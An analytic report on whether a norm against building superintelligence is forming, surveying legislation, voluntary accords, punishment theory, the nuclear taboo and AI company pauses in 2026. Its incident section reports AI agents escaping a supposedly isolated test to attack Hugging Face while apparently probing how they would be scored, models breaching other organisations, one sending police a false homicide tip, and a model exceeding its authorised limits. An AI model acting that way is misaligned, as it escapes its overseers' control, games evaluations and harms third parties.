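The threshold for the pause in the bill is ten times higher than the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the treaty would forbid a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, but the pause would not affect it. Companies could continue under supervision once they had charters, so this half of the bill would codify a norm about how companies develop AI.

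Under the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years, according to The Standard. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and promised a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and said they wanted to hold the companies to them. In a tactic common among norm entrepreneurs, the sponsors used a conduct norm that the companies had accepted to argue for a prohibition that they had not accepted.

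Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". S. 2938, a bipartisan bill from 2025, is closer to that. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the government would evaluate advanced systems, with close attention to projects approaching superintelligence, but the bill would not ban attempts to build it.

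A bill is weak evidence of a norm because any member of Congress can introduce one. The number H.R. 10538 implies that House members had introduced about 10,000 bills since January 2025, and recent Congresses have enacted only 1–2% of bills. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report that Fortune published in September, gave the ban "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

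The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Ansari had no leadership post in any committee. Both bills were still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

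Because of the election, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the timetable from January, which makes a hearing or a vote on a ban much more likely. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, adds that Democrats may not all support 20-year sentences, and that the definition of superintelligence would have to survive constitutional challenge. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and the phrase "most domains" in the definition may be too vague.

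The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the new majority has an opportunity to regulate AI, perhaps with help from some sceptical Republicans, but will find it difficult. The safety assessments and liability rules that Democrats were preparing would strengthen the conduct norm, and they seem far more likely to pass than a ban.

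Landes counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres. About 33 restrictive measures passed, but these were not votes to prohibit superintelligence, since voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

### The Canadian campaign

The Canadian text is less advanced because it is a signed demand with no draft law. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit developing superintelligent AI, defined as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives the same words as the definition in an earlier proposal by Sobel. ControlAI has therefore offered lawmakers two definitions. The one in the British bill is easier for a court to use because it lists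 the authorities that the system would have to defeat.

AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* counts more than 30 supporters in the Canadian parliament at the launch. They include Liberals and Conservatives, including the former Liberal cabinet ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. Whole party groups rarely support a prohibition, so the Bloc's support is more significant than another thirty signatures on an open letter. Still, the Bloc has never governed Canada, and lawmakers who sign a statement do not have to settle the trade-offs a prohibition would involve.

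The government has been more cautious. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, would not say directly whether he thought AI was an existential risk, and answered that "we take all the risks seriously". He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in work on safe AI by Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero. Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but the money is for a safer way to build AI.

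Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates standards for the financial system but has no power to compel governments. A similar body could spread a norm of conduct but would be poorly suited to enforcing a prohibition.

### Agreements without legal force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves room for later regulation. Trump spoke of "self-policing". The accord limits how companies develop AI but does not restrict their goals.

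The accord is useful as evidence mainly because it shows that six competitors and a president who dislikes regulation all thought the public expected outside checks. But a voluntary accord is a poor sign of opinio juris, because a government that calls a measure voluntary implies that the law does not require it. The accord also gives companies an argument against stricter rules, and they might have signed it for that reason alone.

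The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September require even less of the two governments. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. In 1971 the two governments also signed an agreement that required each to notify the other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither step required them to give up nuclear weapons, and both built thousands more. Similarly, both governments could use a channel for AI incidents while trying to build superintelligence. The channel suggests that they both fear accidents, which they might do without sharing any norm against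 superintelligence.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November is narrower and vaguer. It requires humans to remain involved in major military decisions. It is known only from officials' remarks and press reports, since neither government published an agreed text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding limits only military use, so a company or an army could build a superintelligence and still comply, provided a human made the major decisions.

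A commitment can be legally binding without a written text. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by the French president and his ministers had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The judges gave less weight to the form of a promise than to whether the state had spoken clearly and intended to be bound. The Shenzhen understanding is probably not clear enough to be binding, because nobody has defined a major military decision or said how a human must be involved.

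The Shenzhen commitment had a clearer predecessor. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The Shenzhen commitment, made two years later, covers more kinds of decision but was only spoken.

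## Disapproval and punishment

No country has a law against building superintelligence, so no official can punish a company for trying. But people also punish one another without laws, by criticising, resigning, boycotting or refusing to return calls, and these may be the only punishments while a norm is still forming. They are useful evidence because the punisher usually gives up something, such as a customer or a salary, whereas someone who signs a statement of principle gives up very little.

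### Why anyone bothers to punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. This definition makes a norm a matter of degree. It doesn't mention what people think is appropriate, so an observer can apply it by watching what they do.

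Axelrod wanted to know why anyone punishes, since the punisher bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. He simulated groups of 20 players who could cheat at the risk that others would see them. Each act of cheating earned the cheat 3 points and made every other player lose 1. Anyone who saw it could make the cheat lose 9 points by giving up 2 of their own. Players with high scores left more descendants, who inherited their tendencies to cheat and to punish. Punishment tended to die out, because players who left it to others kept their 2 points, and then cheating spread.

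Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish cheating. A player who saw someone cheat and did nothing now risked losing 9 points for each player who noticed. If four of the other players noticed and punished the player for doing nothing, the player lost 36 points, compared with 2 points for punishing the cheat. Cheating became rare in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm.

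Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and found that running it for longer or slightly changing some of its parameters could reverse the result. So a metanorm can sustain a norm, but the simulation doesn't show that it usually will.

Metanorms exist in practice. From about 1970 British students boycotted Barclays because it did business in South Africa under apartheid. The students blamed Barclays for profiting from apartheid laws it had not written, and in 1986 the bank sold its South African subsidiary. The equivalent for superintelligence would be people shunning the chipmakers, cloud providers and governments that help companies build it.

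### Why third parties matter most

A victim's anger is poor evidence of a norm, since almost anyone objects to being hurt. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, therefore reserve the term "social norm" for rules enforced by third parties, people the violation did not affect.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that a norm among states is stable as long as the states it binds mostly comply and still call a breach a breach. It erodes when breaches become common and states no longer describe them as breaches. If the United States breaks the ban on torture and other states condemn the breach, the ban may even become stronger.

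They also separate arguments about how to apply a norm from arguments about whether it is valid. States arguing over the Responsibility to Protect mostly disagreed about when and how to use it, and that kind of disagreement tends to make a norm more precise. Arguments over the ban on commercial whaling also began over how to apply it but shifted to whether it was justified, which weakened the ban. Japan, which had long hunted whales under a scientific exemption, left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

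According to a summary by Dal Mastio and Panizza in *Norms* (2026), a later article by the two scholars (2019) made third-party reactions one of four indicators of a norm's robustness. The others are concordance, compliance and implementation, which is close to institutionalization. For superintelligence, compliance is hard to assess because nobody can build it yet, and the laws and agreements of 2024 to 2026 show little acceptance or implementation of a norm against building it. Third-party reactions are therefore the indicator that can still provide the most new evidence.

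Someone also has to decide that a breach has happened. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, studies how international institutions decide this for torture. In the 1960s and 1970s, the European human rights bodies found that Greece and the United Kingdom had violated the ban, and their definition of torture shaped the 1984 UN convention. No court or committee has a mandate to rule that a company is building superintelligence, so for now critics have to judge for themselves.

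### How the accused respond

Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, studies punishment from the perspective of the states being punished. She distinguishes three ways that states respond to stigma, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people live with a discrediting mark such as a criminal record or a disability.

A stigmatised state can accept the stigma and try to become normal again, as West Germany did after 1945 by facing its Nazi past and tying itself to European institutions. It can also reject the stigma, agreeing that the behaviour is shameful but denying that it is guilty of it. Austria did this in 2000, when the other EU members froze official contacts because a far-right party had joined its government. Or it can treat the stigma as a source of pride, as Cuba did with its isolation by the United States. Since 1992 most governments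 have voted every year at the UN to condemn the American embargo rather than Cuba.

How a state responds to shaming depends on whether it shares the norm and how much power it has. Adler-Nissen expects very powerful states to feel able to ignore shaming. This matters for superintelligence because the companies trying to build it are among the richest in the world, and most are based in the most powerful state.

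She also insists that a label is not enough for full stigma, which brings a loss of status and actual discrimination. A country that scores badly on a corruption index has a label but may not have a stigma. *When Stigmatization Fails*, a study of the response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, attributes the failure of stigmatization partly to costs and a loss of status that were too small to deter another invasion. The norm against conquest still existed, so weak punishment does not prove that there is no norm. The evidence that mattered was that governments imposing sanctions on Russia gave the annexation as their reason.

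### What the punishment is for

A company can be punished for many reasons, and only some of them concern superintelligence. If the punisher would have acted against a company for trying to build superintelligence even without a mishap, the goal itself is probably the offence. The goal probably had nothing to do with the punishment if a company with a different goal would have been treated the same way after the same mishap.

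In the case of He Jiankui, people condemned the act itself. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

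The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, and much of the criticism concerned his secrecy, the parents' consent and the lack of a medical need. But the organisers of the Hong Kong summit on genome editing where he presented his work also concluded that the risks were too great to allow any clinical trials of this kind at that time, so a careful and open experiment would have drawn condemnation too. The case closely matches a conditional prohibition, since the organisers did not rule out such trials for ever.

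The reaction extended beyond He's experiment to a scientist who planned similar work and to people who had known of He's plans. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he planned to edit embryos too. Scientists criticised him before he had done anything, and the Russian health ministry later called the idea premature. Stanford investigated and cleared three faculty members who had known of He's plans, and Rice University investigated He's former doctoral adviser. They faced questions about why they had not spoken up, which is a good example of Axelrod's metanorm.

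He Jiankui moved towards Adler-Nissen's third response. After his release from prison in 2022, he returned to research and told interviewers that he was proud of what he had done.

A company's announcement that it plans to build superintelligence resembles Rebrikov's announcement, because both describe a plan to do something that nobody has done. If a prohibition norm existed, one would expect critics with some power over the company to react to the announcement alone.

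### The incidents of 2026

Governments reacted to a series of security failures. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

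Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The models read public information but did not compromise the systems, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The following month Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

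The companies treated these events as failures. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the most serious unexpected behaviour that OpenAI had seen, and OpenAI paused some of its work. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, OpenAI acknowledged a breach, which is a good sign for a norm that developers must keep their systems under control.

### Who investigated, and why

The broadest investigation is by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, whose spokesperson confirmed it on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, that the agency is examining whether AI companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices and will probably look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and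 Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas request documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies.

The subpoenas therefore concern security breaches and what the companies told the public. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, notes that the probe came amid scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously revealed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agency objects to the aim of building superintelligence, and the law would make it hard to act against a company that announced that aim but hurt nobody. Under the FTC's statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

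The order in which the FTC is approaching companies also suggests that incidents mattered more than goals. Anthropic tends to avoid the word "superintelligence", yet it received a subpoena because its models had got into other people's systems. Meta named a division after superintelligence in 2025, and that alone did not prompt a public FTC inquiry. Meta may still receive a demand, since the agency reportedly plans to send them to other companies later.

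The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, avoids talking about AI tools as if they were people, and has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm that their products cause. Such liability would stop a company from blaming its model for a break-in, but it would not stop the company from building a more capable model that caused no harm. One day before the probe became public, Ferguson also attended the White House meeting at which AI executives signed a voluntary accord. Politicians rarely invite people to sign a pledge at the White House if they consider their work disgraceful.

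The probe may not be a response to the Hugging Face attack, because the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The agency had also written to OpenAI in 2023 to ask about its security practices and its handling of personal data. The investigation is not yet a punishment, since the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the probe. The burden on the companies was therefore mostly legal work, executives' time and bad publicity.

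Eight state attorneys general went further in October and sued OpenAI, claiming that it had violated consumer protection laws. A lawsuit threatens a real penalty, and state officials are third parties in Bendor and Swistak's sense. But consumer law covers how a company treats and informs the public, so the suit is again about conduct. Axios reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the breach at Hugging Face. A senator can investigate anything, including a company's ambitions, so his choice to investigate the breach is more informative than the FTC's choice.

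European regulators face a similar limit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. It can use a request to check whether a company meets its duties under the Act, but not to pursue the company for wanting to build superintelligence. A request could therefore be strong evidence for a conduct norm without being evidence for a prohibition.

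On their own, these investigations are weak evidence that any new norm is emerging, because hacking and misleading customers were already illegal. If a delivery company's software had broken into a rival's servers, prosecutors and senators would have taken an interest too. The investigations are evidence of a norm about AI only where officials go beyond enforcing existing laws, for example by asking whether a company should have run such powerful agents at all.

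### Colleagues, protesters and the Pope

Disapproval by people without legal powers is harder to measure, but it is less constrained because they can object to a goal without a statute. Simmons and Jo (2019) argue in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that scholars should judge a norm by what ordinary publics, rebel groups and campaigners say and do, as well as by what governments do. On superintelligence, disapproval by AI companies' employees probably matters most, because the companies compete hard for them.

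Some employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for a slower pace. Pacing development means continuing it, so the title fits the conduct norm. Engadget describes several calls by AI executives and employees for government intervention, particularly in the development of frontier models. A letter puts little pressure on a company unless its staff are ready to stop work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Their letter objected to the project's purpose, saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and Google let the contract lapse.

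Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his equity had vested, NDTV reported, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the shares made his disapproval expensive, and his warning about what the technology could do is closer to an objection to the goal than to a complaint about office procedures. Anthropic lost one researcher. Similarly, Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the project continued without him. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament, so a resignation can matter later even when it changes nothing at the time.

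Earlier departures, by contrast, were by people who went on to build AI at other companies, as one would expect if they held the conduct norm but not the prohibition norm. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling superintelligent AI, left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever left the same week and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

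Protesters have come closest to condemning the goal of building superintelligence. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for about a month, demanding that the company stop. Another activist, Michaël Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London with a narrower demand, that the company promise to stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did the same. Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban, blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. The legal consequences therefore fell on the people enforcing the would-be norm, as they did on many suffragettes, while the companies faced some awkward press and a blocked entrance.

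Religious leaders can reach people whom regulators and protesters can't. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) warned that putting a human creation in God's place is idolatry. Pope Leo XIV, elected a few months later, chose his name partly because he saw AI as another industrial revolution. He has since addressed AI in an encyclical, one of the weightiest forms of papal teaching. Such statements give critics of the AI companies moral authority that a campaign group lacks.

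The Church can punish as well as teach. Under canon law, a Catholic who procures an abortion is automatically excommunicated if certain conditions are met, but there is no such penalty for working on superintelligence. An encyclical hurts a company only if Catholic employees, investors or politicians act on it, and that effect would be hard to separate from that of other reasons people dislike AI companies.

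### The refusals that did not happen

Where a norm against an activity is strong, people refuse to do business with those who do it. In 2011 the EU restricted exports of drugs that American prisons used for executions, and in 2016 Pfizer blocked sales of its products for that purpose. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has long excluded companies that make nuclear weapons or cluster munitions, whatever their safety record. The same fund held large stakes in Microsoft and Meta when both set up superintelligence teams in 2025, and its ethical rules contained nothing against building superintelligence.

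Governments also kept working with AI developers. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025, six months after Altman wrote that the company was aiming for superintelligence. The same month, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon did break with Anthropic in early 2026, but for almost the opposite of the reason one would expect under a norm against building superintelligence. It declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

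No visible number of recruits avoided companies pursuing superintelligence. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories for its superintelligence division, with some pay packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Investors also rewarded the goal, valuing Sutskever's company at about $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Even Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, did not shun the attacker, and Hugging Face's chief executive briefed the UN Security Council alongside Altman in September.

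How strongly this lack of public refusals counts against the existence of a norm depends on how often refusals would occur if there were one. Suppose that an AI company has 20 major partners and that, under a prohibition norm, each has a 10 per cent chance of publicly refusing to work with it in a given year. The chance of seeing no refusals would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If nobody would refuse without such a norm, a year with no refusals would be about eight times more likely without the norm than with it. But if the norm were only beginning to spread and each partner had a 3 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of seeing no refusals would be 54 per cent, and the ratio would be less than two. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that partners decide independently. Because partners watch one another, the true ratios would be lower. Refusals can also be private,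 as when a student decides never to apply to a laboratory or a fund decides not to invest in one, and these leave no public record.

The absence of refusals is therefore strong evidence against an established prohibition norm, but only weak evidence against one in its first years. The punishments that did occur best fit a conduct norm, because almost everyone who had power over a company and punished it was responding to what its systems had done or what it had told the public. This support is modest, since old rules against hacking and deception explain most of the official reactions. Better evidence for a conduct norm comes from people whom no statute obliged to act, such as the employees who asked for a slower pace and the researchers who left one laboratory for another they considered more careful. Coxon and the hunger strikers come closest to enforcing a prohibition, but so far they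 have suffered more for their disapproval than the companies have.

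## Giving something up to comply

Jacob Coxon gave up his shares to protest what Anthropic was doing. A company or government can make a similar sacrifice by forgoing something it wants because a norm forbids it. Such costly compliance is some of the best evidence that a norm exists. Almost anyone will praise a rule that requires no sacrifice, but an actor that gives up money, time or a military advantage to follow a rule probably has a serious reason.

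It is hard to find out why an actor held back. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, but he may have given up little, because his advisers doubted that these weapons were much use to a country that already had nuclear ones. To count restraint as compliance, a researcher has to show that the actor wanted the forbidden thing, could have had it, and held back because of the norm. In most cases, the evidence for at least one of these points is weak.

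### Four wars and the bomb

Scholars have studied the non-use of nuclear weapons more closely than any other case of restraint. The International Court of Justice could not tell in 1996 why nobody had used them for fifty years. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, tried to find out why the United States had held back by reading records of what its leaders said to one another. She chose four wars in which they had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. The United States used the bomb against Japan in 1945 but not in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf in 1991. The threat of mutual destruction could not be the main reason it held back in those three wars.

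Tannenwald reasoned that if no norm influenced officials, they would discuss using nuclear weapons only in terms of targets, stockpiles, escalation and other consequences for American interests. If a norm did influence them, some would mention it. They might count other people's outrage as a drawback, or they might call using the weapons simply wrong, without weighing the consequences. She also tracked which side of the argument had the burden of proof.

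In 1945, people who doubted that the atomic bomb should be used had to justify their view. Most of the leaders who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it as soon as it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons".

Five years later, the burden of justification had started to shift. In November 1950, Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using atomic weapons in Korea, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington to talk to him. By then Truman personally abhorred the bomb, but his military chiefs also told him the stockpile was small and Korea offered few useful targets, so his restraint alone is weak evidence of a norm.

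Eisenhower is a better test because he wanted to use atomic weapons. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, and he thought them more cost-effective than conventional explosives. On 31 March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that, given world opinion, the United States could not use an atomic bomb at present. Both men resented the norm but took it into account even in a closed meeting of the National Security Council, where they were not trying to impress voters or frighten Moscow.

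US leaders might still have broken the nuclear taboo in Korea. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for atomic attacks on China if the peace talks failed, and a few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented casual use of the weapons and gained time.

The United States lost the war in Vietnam to a country with no nuclear weapons without using its own. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for much of the war, insisted in 1997 that he and his colleagues had thought using them would be wrong, whatever the rest of the world thought. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, saw how firm this feeling was in 1965, when he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to hurl conventional munitions at the enemy. The planners objected even to a version in which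 the explosion would take place in the United States. They can't have been objecting to the damage on the battlefield, because that would have been conventional.

Nixon seems to have had no such scruples. In 1969 his aides prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald counts him as someone who felt bound by a belief he did not share. That is reasonable, but the case is less clear than Eisenhower's. The protesters objected to the war, and most of Duck Hook was conventional, so Nixon might have cancelled it even if nobody had opposed nuclear weapons in particular.

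By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly deliberated about using nuclear weapons. President Bush had decided in December 1990 not to answer even an Iraqi chemical attack with them, although American officials went on hinting that the United States might. A civilian Pentagon official said that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". Officials who have internalized a norm rarely debate breaking it, so they leave few records to study. Bush also may not have given up much, because the coalition could win with conventional weapons.

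### Other reasons for restraint

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and Tannenwald picked wars that it explains poorly. Even in those wars, though, a leader could fear retaliation in a later war or worry about setting an example that other countries would follow. She found little evidence of such worries in the 1950s but more in the Vietnam records, which show that officials feared a wider war with China would force them to use nuclear weapons first, with unpredictable results.

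The argument that the weapons were militarily useless is harder to dismiss. Tannenwald answers that judgments of usefulness partly depended on the norm. During the Korean War, the officers who wanted to use atomic weapons tended to find good targets, and those who opposed it tended to find none. Hardly anyone said the targets were good but the United States should leave them alone. American forces were also unprepared for nuclear war on the battlefield, partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for it. This is plausible, but it makes her claim harder to test. If a norm can cause a shortage of targets, then a shortage that seems to count against the norm can be reinterpreted as evidence for it.

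T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), accepts that something besides deterrence restrained leaders, but he calls it a tradition rather than a taboo. He argues that leaders mostly worried about their reputations and about precedent, and that they kept the option of using the weapons. People who hold a taboo do not normally keep the option of breaking it. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), concedes that the norm differs from other taboos in some ways. No treaty then banned the use of nuclear weapons, and the declared nuclear powers could own them and prepare to use them. She still calls it a taboo, partly because leaders have thought of it as one since the early 1950s. She adds that Washington resisted the norm for decades while protesters, the UN and states without nuclear weapons promoted it. A habit of prudence among powerful states probably would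 not have developed this way.

In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) think that the debate lumps together different reasons for restraint. Self-interested restraint can come from the severity of retaliation or from its likelihood, and the two do not always change together. Moral restraint can come from a belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves or that killing civilians is wrong. They add that people constantly argue over which norm applies, so a moral argument can also end up justifying the use of a weapon.

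These differences matter because several countries are investing in small, accurate nuclear weapons. Someone who objects only to killing civilians may accept such weapons, while someone who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves will still reject them. Accurate weapons also reduce the drawbacks of a nuclear strike, so Goddard and Larkin expect them to weaken some kinds of restraint but not others.

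Restraint over superintelligence divides in a similar way. A company that holds back because its safeguards are inadequate will go ahead once it thinks they have improved, and a conduct norm allows this. Under a conditional prohibition, scientists and the public would make that decision. To tell which norm a company is following, an observer has to look at who decides when the pause ends.

### Biologists who stopped

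Four questions help sort cases of restraint: what the actor gave up, for how long, what reason it stated, and whether self-interest alone would explain the choice. The questions work well for a group of biologists who renounced one of their own goals in the same years that others were trying to build superintelligence.

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might spread unchecked, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that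 it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support work aimed at creating one. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

Some of the scientists who warned against building a mirror cell had wanted to build one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell, but she gave up that long-term goal indefinitely after studying the risks. She said she did so because of the danger to everyone. Self-interest explains part of her decision, since a runaway mirror bacterium would endanger her too. But she also had a selfish reason to continue, because the first laboratory to make a mirror cell would have become famous.

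The sacrifice had limits. The biologists wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly and they may make good drugs. Mirror bacteria were still far off, so the biologists gave up an ambition rather than something they could already make. Adamala also stopped before there was a norm to obey, so her decision shows the conviction of a norm entrepreneur. A biologist who thought the warning exaggerated but held back anyway to avoid disgrace would be better evidence that the norm had spread.

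In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though its recommendations are not binding. Scientists met that year in Paris and Manchester, with support from philanthropic funders, and debated which research to restrict. Many were unsure about mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins, because such ribosomes would be useful for making drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. It is difficult to tell whether funders have complied, because a funder that would refuse to pay for a mirror bacterium has no refusal on record if nobody applies.

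### What the AI companies gave up

Several AI companies held back in the second half of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, after an agent had got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluating and running its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

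Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

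In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and they could publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

Meta delayed its Muse model over what Mark Zuckerberg called safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported in September that, when he mentioned the delay, he implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

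| Episode in 2026 | What was given up | For how long | Stated reason | Would self-interest alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face attack | Largely |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards | Safety and security work | Largely |
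| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release in October | No new date reported | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | Largely |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | Largely |
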